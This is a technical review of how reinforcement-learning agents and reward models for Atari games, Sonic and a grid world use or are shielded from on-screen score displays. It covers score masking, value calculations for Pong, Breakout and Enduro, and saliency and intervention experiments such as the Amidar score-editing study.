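If the model's totals for two clips are 2 and 1, it gives a 73% probability that the person will choose the first. Training adjusts the model so that its probabilities match the person's choices. In some experiments, a program replaced the person and always chose the clip with the higher game reward. A model could then predict nearly every choice by counting changes in the score.

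Christiano and colleagues replaced the score with a black background in all seven of their games because a model could use the score to "trivially infer the reward". They wanted to know whether a model could work out the reward from what happened in the game. A good result with the score visible would have been weak evidence about tasks that have no scoreboard. For similar reasons, they withheld the signals that mark the loss of a life or the end of an episode.

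Breakout's lag would probably not have kept a model of this kind from relying on the digits. Each Atari clip lasted 25 steps, and the training compared only the totals. If a brick breaks on any of the first 24 steps, the new digits appear before the clip ends, so a model that assigned the reward one step late would usually get the same total as one that assigned it on time. Michaud and colleagues' regression model had to match the reward on every step, so assigning it late would have increased that model's error much more.

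Ibarz and colleagues extended the method to nine games and added demonstrations by an expert player. They blacked out the score in the frames given to both the reward model and the agent, to prevent the reward model from inferring the reward from it. Their work is more relevant to Q-networks because the agent was a dueling network with a discount factor of 0.99. They report no matching agent with the score visible, so their results do not show whether hiding it hurt the agent's performance.

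In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) were worried about a different shortcut. Their reward model learned from whole playthroughs ranked from worst to best, and they hid the score so that the model could not rely on, for example, the number of digits. For most of their eight games, they trained on pairs of excerpts in which the one from the better playthrough started no earlier than the other. If the score were visible, the better excerpt would usually show a higher total, and a model could rank the pair correctly from that total alone, without detecting any change in it.

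Such a model would produce a strange reward. Suppose it gave 1 unit per step for each digit in the score. An agent with 100 points on the display would collect 3 units per step just for staying alive. Points already won would then be part of the value after all, because they would keep producing reward at every step, whereas the emulator rewards each point only once.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) raise the same concern in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*. They trained reward models for six Atari games, ranking play by how much random noise they had added to a policy. They masked the score because, they say, reward models often focus mainly on it when it is visible, but they give no measurements of this.

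The groups differed in how much they hid:

| Work | Hidden in every game | Also hidden in particular games |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Score | Beam Rider: number of enemy ships; Enduro: speedometer |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Score | None mentioned |
| Brown and colleagues | Score and lives | Beam Rider: sector and number of enemy ships; Enduro: bottom half of the dashboard; Seaquest: divers and oxygen; Hero: power and inventory |
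| Li and colleagues (2023) | All score-related pixels | None mentioned |

Hiding the extra items makes sense, since a count of remaining enemies falls whenever the player destroys one and could replace the score as a reward cue. Such cues are easy to miss. Brown and colleagues hid the bottom half of the Enduro dashboard, but their saliency maps still show some attention to the odometer, which goes up as the car moves forward and so can substitute for a score.

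Brown and colleagues, like the 2023 paper, describe the mask as part of learning and predicting rewards, but neither source says that it also hid the score from the agent. This matters when using such work as evidence about agents, because an agent can see the whole screen even if the score is masked for the reward model that trains it.

Masking the score can introduce errors. Ibarz and colleagues accidentally discovered that their mask was slightly misaligned between the expert's demonstrations and the agent's frames. In the games that depended most on demonstrations, this cut the agent's scores to zero. The score was hidden in both sets of frames, so the network had not lost any information about points. It probably learned the expert's moves for frames with one mask border and then received frames with another. Adding noise and more regularization, which limits how closely a network fits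 its training data, did not solve the problem. Changing a few pixels near the score can evidently disrupt a Q-network for reasons unrelated to reward, and an experimenter who hides the score only after training has to rule out this effect.

### Recent work

Two recent papers suggest that whether researchers mask the score now depends on what they want from the model. Kim trained reward predictors for 26 Atari games and does not mention hiding the score in any of them. The predictors supplied rewards inside a world model, a network that generates imagined play so that an agent can practise without the real game. They learned from recorded play that included the emulator's rewards. Kim needed accurate predictions and was not testing whether a network could infer the purpose of a game, so the result would still be valid if the predictors had relied on the score.

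The score display could still have caused false rewards, because a digit may change by mistake in an imagined frame, and a predictor that relied on the display would then predict a reward. Kim was concerned about false rewards in general, because an agent can learn to exploit them, and chose the predictors whose positive predictions were most often correct. Kim does not report which parts of the picture the predictors used. The predictors also received the last four rewards as a separate input, so they had a record of recent scoring even without the digits.

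In the other example, a 2025 study of confounding, Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the 2023 paper) hid the score from the agents. They blacked out the score and the remaining time in Boxing, along with the area outside the ring and the right half of the ring, to stop the agents from relying on features that merely correlate with good play. The agents were DQN variants trained on the game's own reward, so there was no reward model to protect.

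## When does the score carry real information about the rest of the game?

The displayed score carries real information when the rules make future reward depend on it. Li and colleagues note in their 2025 study of confounding that a Boxing match ends as soon as either player lands 100 hits. A player who has landed 99 can therefore land only one more. A correct value estimate is lower at 99 hits than at 50, even if the rest of the picture is the same, so it is reasonable for a network to respond to those digits. Pong, Breakout and Enduro have similar rules. With the usual discount factor, though, the score makes little difference unless such a limit is less than about 15 seconds of play away.

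### What makes the score a state feature

The score is a state feature if two screens that differ only in the score shown have different true values for the same player, regardless of the network's estimates.

One way to check is to pause the game and change only the score in the console's memory. If the player's later rewards change, the score is a state feature. Painting new digits onto the picture is a different intervention, because it changes the network's input but not the game.

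In Freeway, editing the displayed score would not change the rest of the game. The player guides a chicken across a busy road, and each crossing earns a reward and sends the chicken back to the start, according to *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021) notes that the game stops after a fixed number of steps. Neither description mentions a rule that depends on the score, and the player faces the same crossing with 5 points as with 20. If a value network for Freeway responded to the score, it would have to be for another reason, such as high scores tending to appear late in the game. Freeway is therefore a useful control for experiments on the other games.

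### Pong

Pong ends when one side scores 21 points, according to *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025). The agent gets a reward of 1 for each point it wins and -1 for each point it loses.

Suppose that a strong agent wins every rally, and that just after each point the next one is 60 steps away, or four seconds of play. With γ = 0.99, the next point contributes 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55 to the value and the one after it contributes 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30. If the agent needs n more points to finish the game, then

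V = γ⁶⁰ + γ¹²⁰ + … + γ⁶⁰ⁿ.

| Agent's score | Points left | V just after a point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 19 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 18 | 3 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 5 | 1.15 |
| 11 | 10 | 1.21 |
| Any, if the game had no limit | No limit | 1.21 |

For the first half of the game, the score has almost no effect on the value. At 20 points, the value is less than half what it would be in a game without a limit.

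The gap grows during the rally. When the ball is about to pass the opponent and the reward will arrive on the next step, the value early in the game is about 2.2, made up of 1 for this point and 1.2 for later points. At 20 points the value is exactly 1, because the game then ends and the target is the reward alone. A network that ignored the digits would give both screens the same estimate, which training would leave at about 2.1, the average over the 21 winning shots in a game. That is far too high for the last shot, so training favors distinguishing a score of 20 from lower scores.

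These numbers depend on how well the agent plays. If it loses every rally, all the signs change. The value is -1.21 early in the game and -0.55 when the opponent has 20 points, so a high score for the opponent raises the value because the losses are about to stop. Li and colleagues list an average result of -20.7 for random play in Pong, so a new agent starts out close to this case. As the agent improves, nearing the end of the game starts to lower the value instead of raising it, and the network has to unlearn what it first learned about the digits.

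An agent that wins exactly half its rallies has a value of 0 just after a point at any score, because each later rally is worth nothing on average. For an agent that wins three rallies in four, both players' scores matter:

| Agent's score | Opponent's score | V just after a point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.27 |

The value is lower at 20–0 than at 0–20 because this agent usually wins the next rally, which ends the game at 20–0 but not at 0–20.

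### How close the limit has to be

The calculation for the strong Pong agent applies to any game that pays a reward of 1 at regular intervals and then stops. If the rewards are T steps apart and n of them remain, then

V = V∞ × (1 − γⁿᵀ),

where V∞ is the value if the rewards never stopped. The part in brackets depends only on nT, the number of steps until the last reward. With γ = 0.99 it is 0.9 when the last reward is 229 steps away, which is about 15 seconds of play. Beyond that, the limit lowers the value by less than a tenth.

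In Pong, 229 steps is about four points. In a game with faster scoring, the same span covers more points. Suppose a boxer lands a punch every 10 steps and takes none. Far from the score limit that ends the match, the value is about 9.5. It falls to 8.2 with 20 hits left, 3.7 with five left and 0.9 with one left. Li and colleagues' demonstrator averaged 89 points in Boxing, so a good agent can get this close to the limit. A match also ends when time runs out, so the on-screen clock is a state feature too. With one second left, a boxer who is 50 hits from the limit has almost nothing more to gain.

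A higher discount factor makes the score matter for longer. With γ = 0.999, the strong Pong agent's value is 11.6 at the start, 7.3 with ten points left and 0.94 with one left, so the digits are informative throughout the game. This may partly explain why the agents in Guo and colleagues' study attended to status displays only when distant rewards counted for more, although Guo and colleagues did not test that explanation.

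Some games also award an extra life at a certain score. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 points and the player is on the last life. At 9,980 points, one more hit would earn a life and let the game continue after the next fatal mistake, but at 5,000 it would not. The two screens have different values if such a mistake is likely soon. However, many DQN set-ups treat the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training. The target for that step is then the reward alone, however many lives remain. Neither an extra life nor being close to the threshold therefore adds to the value that such a network learns.

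### Breakout

In Breakout, the score shows which of two walls the player is on. According to Atari's rules for the 1978 cartridge, a second wall appears when the player destroys the first, and a player who destroys both gets the maximum of 864 points and wins.

The evidence favours a maximum of 864, although some sources give other figures. Itaya and colleagues tested four versions of their actor-critic agent for 100 games each, and every version's best score was exactly 864. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead, also reached 864, according to *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026). Zahavy and colleagues give 896, or two screens worth 448 points each, and *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024) gives 432.

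The brick values also support the figure of 432 points for one wall. The wall has six rows, and Atari lists two colours of brick worth 7 points, two worth 4 and two worth 1, so one brick from each row adds up to 24 points. A wall of 432 points has 18 bricks in each row. No wall with six equal rows could be worth 448 points, half of 896, because 448 is not a multiple of 24. The figure of 896 probably comes from the arcade original, which had eight rows, according to Pixelated Arcade, a website about old games. Eight rows of 14 bricks, with two rows each at 1, 3, 5 and 7 points, would be worth 448.

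Suppose an agent breaks a brick every 30 steps, never misses the ball, and gets the second wall as soon as it finishes the first. Clipping makes every brick worth 1.

| Picture | Displayed score | V just after a brick |
|---|---|---|
| Full first wall | 0 | 2.84 |
| Full second wall | 432 | 2.84 |
| One brick left in the first wall | 425 to 431 | 2.84 |
| One brick left in the second wall | 857 to 863 | 0.74 |

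In Breakout, the score is essential when one brick is left, because it shows whether another wall will follow. After the first wall there are 108 more bricks to hit, and after the second there are none. The real difference in future reward is probably smaller, because the last few bricks are hard to hit. Zahavy and colleagues saw their DQN spend long periods with only a few bricks left while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without touching them. The network should ignore the score when the wall is full, because the next several seconds are the same on both walls.

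They suspected that reliance on the score hurt the network on the second wall, because the best agents of the time scored only around 450. The first wall is worth 432, so an agent with 450 had barely started on the second. That fits their suspicion, but a ball stuck in a fixed pattern near the end of the first wall could also hold scores down. Agent57, a successor of DQN, later reached 790, according to *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback*.

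A network also has to experience a rule before it can learn from it. The same source reports that an early DQN averaged 168 points and reached 225 at best, so it never finished the first wall. Such an agent never experiences the end of rewards at 864 points, so it cannot learn from the two-wall rule to use the score when estimating value.

### Enduro's countdown

The value map in Wang and colleagues' dueling network paper comes from Enduro, where it is less clear what "the score" is. According to the publisher's manual (Activision, 1983), the dashboard shows an odometer, the day of the race, and the number of cars the player still has to pass that day. The car count starts at 200 on the first day and 300 on each later day, and falls by one for every car the player passes. Green flags appear when the player has passed enough cars, and the game ends if the player hasn't done so by daybreak.

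The manual treats the odometer and the day as the player's result, but the reward, according to the Farama Foundation's *Enduro* page, is 1 point for each car overtaken. The number that follows the reward most closely is therefore the countdown, which goes down when reward arrives. Ibarz and colleagues describe points that arrive continuously, in proportion to speed. This fits the odometer better than the reward, although a faster car usually also passes more cars.

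Wang and colleagues do not specify which digits their value stream attended to. If it was the countdown, those digits may have helped the network predict future reward. The manual says that a player who keeps driving after the flags appear earns extra miles, but it does not mention extra credit for passing cars. If the reward follows the countdown, it stops when the countdown reaches zero and resumes only on the next in-game day.

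Suppose this is so, and that the agent passes a car every 20 steps. With 150 cars left and plenty of daylight, its value just after passing one is about 4.5. With three cars left it is about 2.0, and once the flags are up it is close to zero until the next day is near. The road could look the same in all three cases. A network that used the countdown would raise its estimate when the number was higher, because more cars would be left to pass. If it used the odometer as a sign of progress or speed, a higher reading could lower the estimate instead.

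A saliency map does not show the direction of the effect, so the published map fits both explanations. Comparing one network's maps with 150 cars left and with three left would help to separate them, because the countdown should matter much more with three left. Brown and colleagues evidently thought this part of the dashboard was informative, since they masked it to conceal the car's position in the race.

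### Relevant to the value but not to the move

An agent playing Pong should return the ball at 20–0 just as it would at 0–0, but it has one point left to win instead of 21. A value estimate that ignored the score would therefore be less accurate, even if the agent won every game. Li and colleagues' point that an agent can win Pong without the scoreboard is a good argument about how it chooses moves, but not about how it estimates value.

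Early in the game, winning a rally gives the strong agent a reward of 1 plus the value of the rest of the game, and losing gives it -1 plus almost the same value, so the difference is about 2. At 20–0, winning gives it 1 and nothing more. Losing gives it -1 and a chance to win the next rally, for a total of -1 + 0.99 × 0.55 ≈ -0.46, so the difference is only 1.46. Winning is better in both cases, and the best move is the same.

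However, the size of the advantage does change, so the score adds only approximately the same amount to every action's Q-value in Pong. Near the end of the game, a dueling network's advantage stream can therefore be slightly more accurate if it also responds to the score, even though this response need not change how the agent ranks the moves.

For a human player, the score often affects the choice of move as well. A boxer who leads by 50 points with a few seconds left can win the match by staying out of reach. But the emulator rewards points and not winning the match, so a Q-network gains no extra reward by protecting a lead. It should keep trying to land punches and avoid taking them, whatever the score.

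Enduro's countdown could affect the best move for an agent that looks far enough ahead. In Activision's manual, the game's designer, Larry Miller, advises players to go only as fast as necessary to pass the required number of cars, because at top speed they will keep hitting other cars. One player in the Atari forum thread *HSC Season 2 Week 1 Enduro* aims to have the countdown below 75 to 100 cars when the fog begins, and can then drive more slowly through the difficult parts of the course.

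The usual discount factor gives a DQN little incentive to learn this strategy. At one car every 20 steps, passing 200 cars takes 4,000 steps, or more than four minutes. A reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so the loss of the next day's rewards barely affects the Q-values until daybreak is close, when it may be too late to pass the remaining cars.

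## Does the network use the score as a clock?

The network might use the score as a clock, but the best evidence comes from outside Atari. In a Sonic the Hedgehog experiment, an agent that saw only the on-screen scoreboard reached the same training reward as agents that saw the whole screen. For Q-networks, the main claim is a conjecture that reliance on the score kept DQN from getting far into Breakout's second wall. Later results are compatible with this but do not test it.

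### How a score can tell the time

Changing the displayed score in Freeway would not affect the rest of the game, but high scores appear late in the game. In a hypothetical simplified version that lasts 2,000 steps, the agent crosses the road every 60 steps and finishes with 33 points, and only the score shows how much time has passed. When the display shows 32, the agent has time for one more crossing, so the value just after a crossing is 0.55, compared with 1.21 early in the game. A network that lowers its estimate at 32 will be right as long as the agent keeps the same pace.

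A clock can also help in the middle of a game if events always come in the same order. Suppose hits in a shooting game usually come 20 steps apart, but the screen always stays empty for 150 steps after the eighth. The value is about 1.2 just after the eighth hit and about 4.5 just after a hit far from any pause. If the screen looks the same after every hit, the score is the only sign that a pause is coming.

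The network could use the score as a clock without recognizing the digits as a number. Each total produces its own pattern of grey pixels, and training only has to link that pattern with what usually follows. If hits are worth different amounts, the exact totals vary from game to game, but the leading digits still show roughly how far the game has gone.

A DQN has few other ways to track time, because its frame stack covers only a fifth of a second. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured how much a clock helps a network without memory. The agents were trained with A2C and had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world, where they saw only the cells in front of them. An agent with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than a smaller agent without memory. A memoryless agent as large as the one with memory came within 3.3 points of it when it was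 given the current step number. Without the step number, the extra size brought no measurable gain. A simple linear model could recover the step number from the internal state of the agent with memory, so that agent had evidently learned to track time on its own.

Under that task's rules, the reward for picking up the ball falls from almost 1 at the start to about 0.1 at the time limit, so the clock was still useful on maps the agents had never seen.

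Some Atari games have time limits too. Pitfall! ends after twenty minutes, and *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how to keep it going by rewriting the two bytes of console memory that store the minutes and seconds. Those bytes determine how much of the game is left, so time is part of the game's state. A score that rose steadily with time could serve as a clock. With the usual discount factor, however, a time limit has little effect on a state's value until about the last 15 seconds.

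### Repetition and randomness

The score is a good clock only if the agent plays each game in much the same way. This is possible because the emulator produces the same frames from the same start and actions, unless the software adds randomness. An agent could then play well from a fixed list of moves, without using the screen as input. Mnih and colleagues noted that an earlier method, HNeat, produced deterministic policies that always got the same score. But they tested DQN with 5% of its actions chosen at random, or about 50 in a game of 1,000 steps.

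One common way to add randomness is a random start, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of frames. The Farama Foundation's Gymnasium library allows up to 30 by default, or half a second of play. This is a weak safeguard, because a deterministic agent would still have only about 30 different games to play, and a network could learn them all.

The other is sticky actions, in which the emulator sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its last action, adding randomness throughout the game. If the chance of a repeat is 25% and a plan requires 20 changes of action, all 20 take effect on time in only about 0.3% of attempts. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*, part of a widely used library of learning algorithms, uses random starts by default but not sticky actions.

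Randomness makes the score a less accurate clock. If the time per crossing in the simplified Freeway typically varies by 2 steps, the independent variations add up to about 2 × √30 ≈ 11 steps after 30 crossings, so the score still gives the time to within a second. If each crossing varies by 15 steps, the total is about 82 steps, which is longer than a whole crossing. The network can then still use the score to distinguish early from late, but not to determine whether there is time for one more point.

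A DQN's training data vary even more than its final play. The agent takes random actions to explore, and its stored records come from many earlier versions of the network. A weak early version takes longer to reach 10 points than a later one, so the same score appears at different times in the game.

### When the clock is wrong

A state feature remains reliable when a game takes an unusual course, because the rules still apply, but a score used as a clock does not. The table shows what happens in the simplified Freeway if a network has learned to estimate value from the score in games where points came at the usual pace.

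| Course of the game | Displayed score | Steps left | True value | Estimate from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 10 | 1,400 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Usual pace | 32 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Agent has lost 600 steps to traffic | 22 | 80 | 0.55 | 1.21 |
| Agent crosses every 50 steps | 32 | 400 | 1.50 | 0.55 |

The delayed agent has time for only one more crossing, but its score is typical of the middle of the game, so the estimate is more than twice the true value. The estimate for the faster agent is too low, because its score is typical of a game that is nearly over when it still has time for eight crossings. In Pong, by contrast, a player with 20 points needs one more to finish the game, however long it took to score them.

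Whether the score serves as a clock or a state feature, the network learns the same kind of link between a pattern of digits and the rewards that followed it. The difference lies in the game, and it can be seen only when the score doesn't match the usual course of play. If an agent always plays the same way, a network that uses the score as a clock can be as accurate as one that uses it as a state feature.

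### Sonic the Hedgehog

The clearest demonstration that a network can rely on an on-screen display in this way comes from Sonic the Hedgehog, a game where the player runs and jumps through a scrolling landscape. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000, then tested them on 11 new levels. The agents earned reward for horizontal progress, not points.

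Song and colleagues used Greydanus and colleagues' method to make saliency maps, which highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, as well as clouds and other parts of the background. They say this is because all of these are correlated with progress through the level. As the agent moves forward, the timer advances and the background moves backward.

An agent trained with only the scoreboard visible still reached a training reward of 5,000, even though it could not see the ground, the obstacles or its own character. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map, which can show that a display affects the output but not that an agent could learn from the display alone. The agent had presumably learned which moves tended to work at each scoreboard reading.

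It is hard to say how much of the 5,000 came from the clock. The reward was for horizontal progress, so an agent might earn much of it on any level by running forward and jumping often. Song and colleagues do not report how much an agent earns with a blank screen, which would have shown what the display added.

Agents trained on the full picture earned only about a fifth as much reward on the new levels as in training. A clock learned on one level would work poorly on another, but this can explain only a small part of the drop, because blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the test reward by only about 10%.

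The result only partly applies to DQN. NatureCNN, one of the two networks Song and colleagues tested, has the same convolutional design as the 2015 DQN, so a network with that design can probably pick up this sort of information from a small display. However, the agents learned a policy directly instead of learning Q-values. Song and colleagues also say it is unclear whether another of their findings, that larger networks often generalize better, would hold for Q-learning.

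A bigger obstacle is that the display includes a timer, which advances whatever the agent does. Song and colleagues did not test the score and the timer separately, so the agent could have ignored the score completely. An Atari score doesn't change between points and depends on how well the agent plays, so it is a less reliable clock than a timer.

In one respect, Atari should make a clock easier to learn, because the agent has much less to memorize. Song and colleagues tested memorization on an artificial control problem, in which the network saw only a picture of the system's state, scrambled differently on each level. NatureCNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50. An Atari agent usually plays the same game from nearly the same start. It is also normally tested on the game it trained on, where relying on a clock may not hurt its performance. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) considers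 a similar possibility in Amidar, where an agent might use the score to look up its next move.

### DQN and the second wall in Breakout

Zahavy and colleagues suggested that if a DQN has overfitted to the score pixels, it may fail to apply what it learned on Breakout's first wall to the second, even though the two differ only in the score. As evidence, they noted that the best agents of the time scored only around 450 points, barely more than the first wall is worth.

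Using the score as a clock could cause this problem. On the first wall, the network sees a full set of bricks only when the score is low, and scores above 400 only when a few bricks are left and rewards are rare. The second wall starts with a full set of bricks and a score of 432, a combination the network has never seen. If the network has learned that scores above 400 mean few rewards, it will give this screen too low a value.

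A low estimate alone would not spoil the agent's play, because lowering every action's Q-value equally leaves the best move the same. For the conjecture to be right, high scores must also change which action has the highest Q-value. They could, because the network's layers mix the digits with the rest of the picture and it has had little training on high-scoring frames. But Zahavy and colleagues' saliency maps show only that the score affects the value estimate, so they don't support the claim that it changes the agent's choice of action.

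Training should also correct the network's errors if the agent visits the second wall often enough, since each brick it breaks there produces a target well above the network's estimate. Such visits may be rare. If a game lasts 5,000 steps, one game in ten reaches the second wall, and the agent then survives for 90 steps, only about one training record in 550 comes from the second wall. This lack of practice is compatible with Zahavy and colleagues' explanation, because it matters only if the network uses the score. For a network that ignored the score, the second wall would be the same as the first, so it would already have had plenty of practice.

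A better alternative explanation is that agents rarely finished the first wall, because the ball got stuck in a fixed pattern when few bricks were left. That could happen whether or not the network used the score.

An average of 450 doesn't show whether the agent has trouble with the second wall. If 19 games in 20 end at 428 points and the agent clears both walls for 864 in the other, the average is about 450, even though the agent has no trouble with the second wall. The scores of individual games would be more informative, but Zahavy and colleagues do not report them. Many games ending just below 432 would suggest that the agent gets stuck on the last bricks, while many ending just above it would suggest trouble with the second wall.

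### Did the agents that cleared both walls see the score?

Actor-critic agents later cleared both walls. The four versions of Itaya and colleagues' A3C agent averaged between 596 and 662 points over 100 games each. A game that ends at the first wall can score no more than 432 points, and the maximum is 864, so even the version with the lowest average must have gone beyond the first wall in at least 38 games. *RL A3C Pytorch*, a public implementation of A3C with a memory, averaged as high as 859.57 points over 100 games in one version of the Breakout software and 739.30 in another.

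These agents may not have seen the score. *RL A3C Pytorch* refers to an earlier program, Kostrikov's *pytorch-a3c* (2018), which cuts the top 34 rows, including Breakout's score, off every frame before shrinking it. If *RL A3C Pytorch* kept that step, the two walls looked identical to its agent. The agent's success would then fit Zahavy and colleagues' conjecture but not confirm it, because the agent also differed from DQN in its algorithm and memory. If the agents did see the score, their results would show that a visible score does not prevent a network from playing well on the second wall.

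Kostrikov's program also contains "a quick hack" that ends a test game when the agent has chosen the same action 100 times in a row, to prevent it from getting stuck. This may be a different problem from a ball bouncing in a fixed pattern, but it shows that agents can get stuck without seeing the score.

Itaya and colleagues say they shrank the game screen to 80 by 80 pixels, but not whether they cropped it first. Either is plausible, since *Frame Skipping and Preprocessing for Deep Q-Networks on Atari 2600 Games* describes cropping off Breakout's score as optional. Without the code or a sample frame, their results can't be used as evidence for or against the conjecture.

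Agent57, the DQN successor that reached 790 points, may be a better test. If it used the whole frame, as the 2015 DQN did, it played most of the second wall with the score in view. That would rule out the strongest version of the conjecture, that a Q-network that sees the score can't learn to play the second wall. But Agent57 had a memory and much more training than the 2015 DQN, so the score could still have slowed the earlier network down.

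## What happens when the displayed score is changed in a trained agent?

In the most direct test so far, an actor-critic agent playing Amidar earned fewer points after researchers scrambled its score display. Its performance seems to have dropped less when they froze the score or made it count down. The researchers measured how well the agent played but not how its value estimates changed. Recent software makes it easy to run the same test on a Q-network, but nobody seems to have published a result.

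### Explanations without experiments

A saliency map does not show what a network uses a bright region for, which is usually what researchers want to know. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen examined 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Researchers took a bright region to be the agent's focus in all 46 claims, and went on to explain the agent's behaviour in 40. Only three claims came with a further experiment, and none of the 21 based on Jacobian maps did.

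The claims about the score are all untested, including Zahavy and colleagues' suggestion that a DQN may overfit to the score in Breakout and Mott and colleagues' remarks about the score in Ms. Pac-Man and other games.

Another untested claim concerns Enduro's countdown of cars left to pass. In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018), Yang, Bai and colleagues studied an agent based on Rainbow, a descendant of DQN. When the agent had 13 cars left to pass, one of its two attention maps moved from the cars to the countdown, and they wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". They also report that after reaching the day's target, the agent gets no more reward until the next day starts. If so, the countdown is a state feature, and a simpler explanation is that the network responded to it because it had just become useful for estimating value. Assuming the agent passes one car every 20 steps,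 13 cars take 260 steps, and the coming pause in rewards lowers the value by about 7%. The effect grows with each car passed. Neither explanation has been tested, but an experimenter could test the simpler one by changing the countdown without changing the road.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues also object to how saliency methods alter the image. Blurring a patch or painting it grey produces an image that the game would never draw. The network learned only from real game images, so its output for altered ones may not mean much.

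*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), a later study, tested saliency maps on DQNs trained on four games, still altering only the pixels. One test starts with a black image and reveals the real one 1.2% at a time, beginning with the pixels the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the agent's confidence in its move should rise quickly. The test can show whether a map has found the pixels that matter, but not what the network uses them for.

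Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the state of the game and letting the game draw the new screen. They used this method to test the popular belief that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. Their saliency map was bright at the tunnel, which seemed to support the belief. But when they mirrored the bricks, moving the tunnel to the other side, the bright region did not move with it. The saliency pattern still differed from the original when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. The brightness depended on the tunnel's location, so it was not evidence of a general strategy.

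The same approach works for the score. If an experimenter sets it to 150, the game draws a sharp 150 in the right place. But the resulting input is not always one that could occur in ordinary play. If the score normally only rises, a reset makes it appear to fall in the next three frame stacks. The new score may also not match the rest of the screen. In Amidar, the player earns points by covering segments of track, so a score of 0 does not normally appear when half the board is covered. These inputs are unfamiliar to the network, though less strange than a blurred patch.

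### The Amidar experiment

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player moves along a grid of tracks, earns points for covering each segment for the first time, and has to avoid enemies. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) built Toybox, a rewrite of Amidar, Breakout and Space Invaders that lets an experimenter pause a game, edit its state and resume play. They trained agents with three actor-critic algorithms and found similar performance in Toybox and the original games.

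Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to train an A2C agent to play Amidar, with the same convolutional design as the 2015 DQN and a discount factor of 0.99. In the agent's saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. They considered two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or it might use the score to look up its next move. The second is possible because Amidar is deterministic, so a given score, such as 57, could mark a particular point on a memorized route.

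They tested the lookup explanation by changing the score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it every 5 to 20 steps with a random number from 1 to 200;
- fixing it at a number from 0 to 200 for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and subtracting 1 to 20 points at every step.

Atrey and colleagues averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of play. All four changes to the displayed score (resets, random numbers, a fixed score and a countdown) affected the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early. They single out the resets and random numbers as making the agent play worse, which suggests that the fixed score and the countdown did less harm. They plot the total reward over time but do not state the size of each drop.

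The score's saliency, by contrast, stayed close to its original course under all four changes, so the maps did not indicate which changes would hurt the agent. This is less surprising given that the main method, object saliency, paints over an object with the background colour and measures how much the output changes. It therefore measures the effect of removing the score, not of changing it from 50 to 150.

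Atrey and colleagues also checked whether reward and saliency changed together. They compared both with their values in the unmodified game at each step, then calculated the correlation between the two differences for three kinds of saliency map.

| Change to the score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Jacobian saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets to 0 | 0.274 | -0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random numbers | 0.142 | -0.02 | 0.281 |
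| Fixed number | 0.041 | -0.02 | 0.286 |
| Countdown from 3,000 | 0.119 | -0.09 | 0.261 |

These correlations are weak. Even for the largest, 0.286, differences in saliency account for only about 8% of the variation in reward differences.

According to the paper's main text, the correlations for object saliency are insignificant in all but one case. In its appendix, however, all but one are significant. The exception is the fixed score, whose p-value of 0.20 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The error matters little because the p-values are unreliable anyway. They are about what 1,000 independent measurements would give, but the steps of a game are not independent. If the agent misses a point early on, its total is still one point lower hundreds of steps later.

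Early deaths are another problem. When an agent died, Atrey and colleagues set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps and kept the reward at its last total. An early death therefore lowered both saliency and reward compared with the unmodified game, which alone could produce a weak positive correlation.

### Was the agent following a memorized route?

Fixing the displayed score seems to have harmed the agent's play less than randomizing it, which is evidence against the idea that the agent used the score purely to look up its place on a memorized route. If it did, a fixed score should hurt about as much as a random one. With the display stuck at 120, the agent would keep choosing the moves for 120 points and would soon leave the route.

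Another possibility is that unfamiliar changes in the digits disturb the network. This would explain why random numbers hurt more than a fixed score, but it does not fit the countdown result. Every frame stack contains a change made by the experimenter during the countdown, compared with only about a quarter of stacks with random numbers, so the countdown should have done the most harm.

The countdown may not have lasted long. If each decrease was a new random number from 1 to 20, the score would have reached zero after about 290 steps on average. Atrey and colleagues do not say what the display showed after that. If it stayed at 0, the displayed score was fixed for most of the test.

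Alternatively, the agent may have chosen its moves mainly from the positions of the player, the enemies and the uncovered track, with the score making a difference only at some junctions. With a fixed score, it would then play consistently, though a little differently from usual. With random scores, it might turn left when the display read 40 and turn back when it read 160, losing time as the enemies approached. This explanation does not easily account for the resets, because a score that returns to 0 every few steps probably stays near 0 and so should have much the same effect as a low fixed score. An experimenter could test whether the sudden drops worsened play by comparing the resets with a score fixed at 0, but Atrey and colleagues report only an average over fixed scores between 0 and 200.

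None of these explanations fits all four results well. The results come from only one kind of agent and one game, so their order could also be partly accidental.

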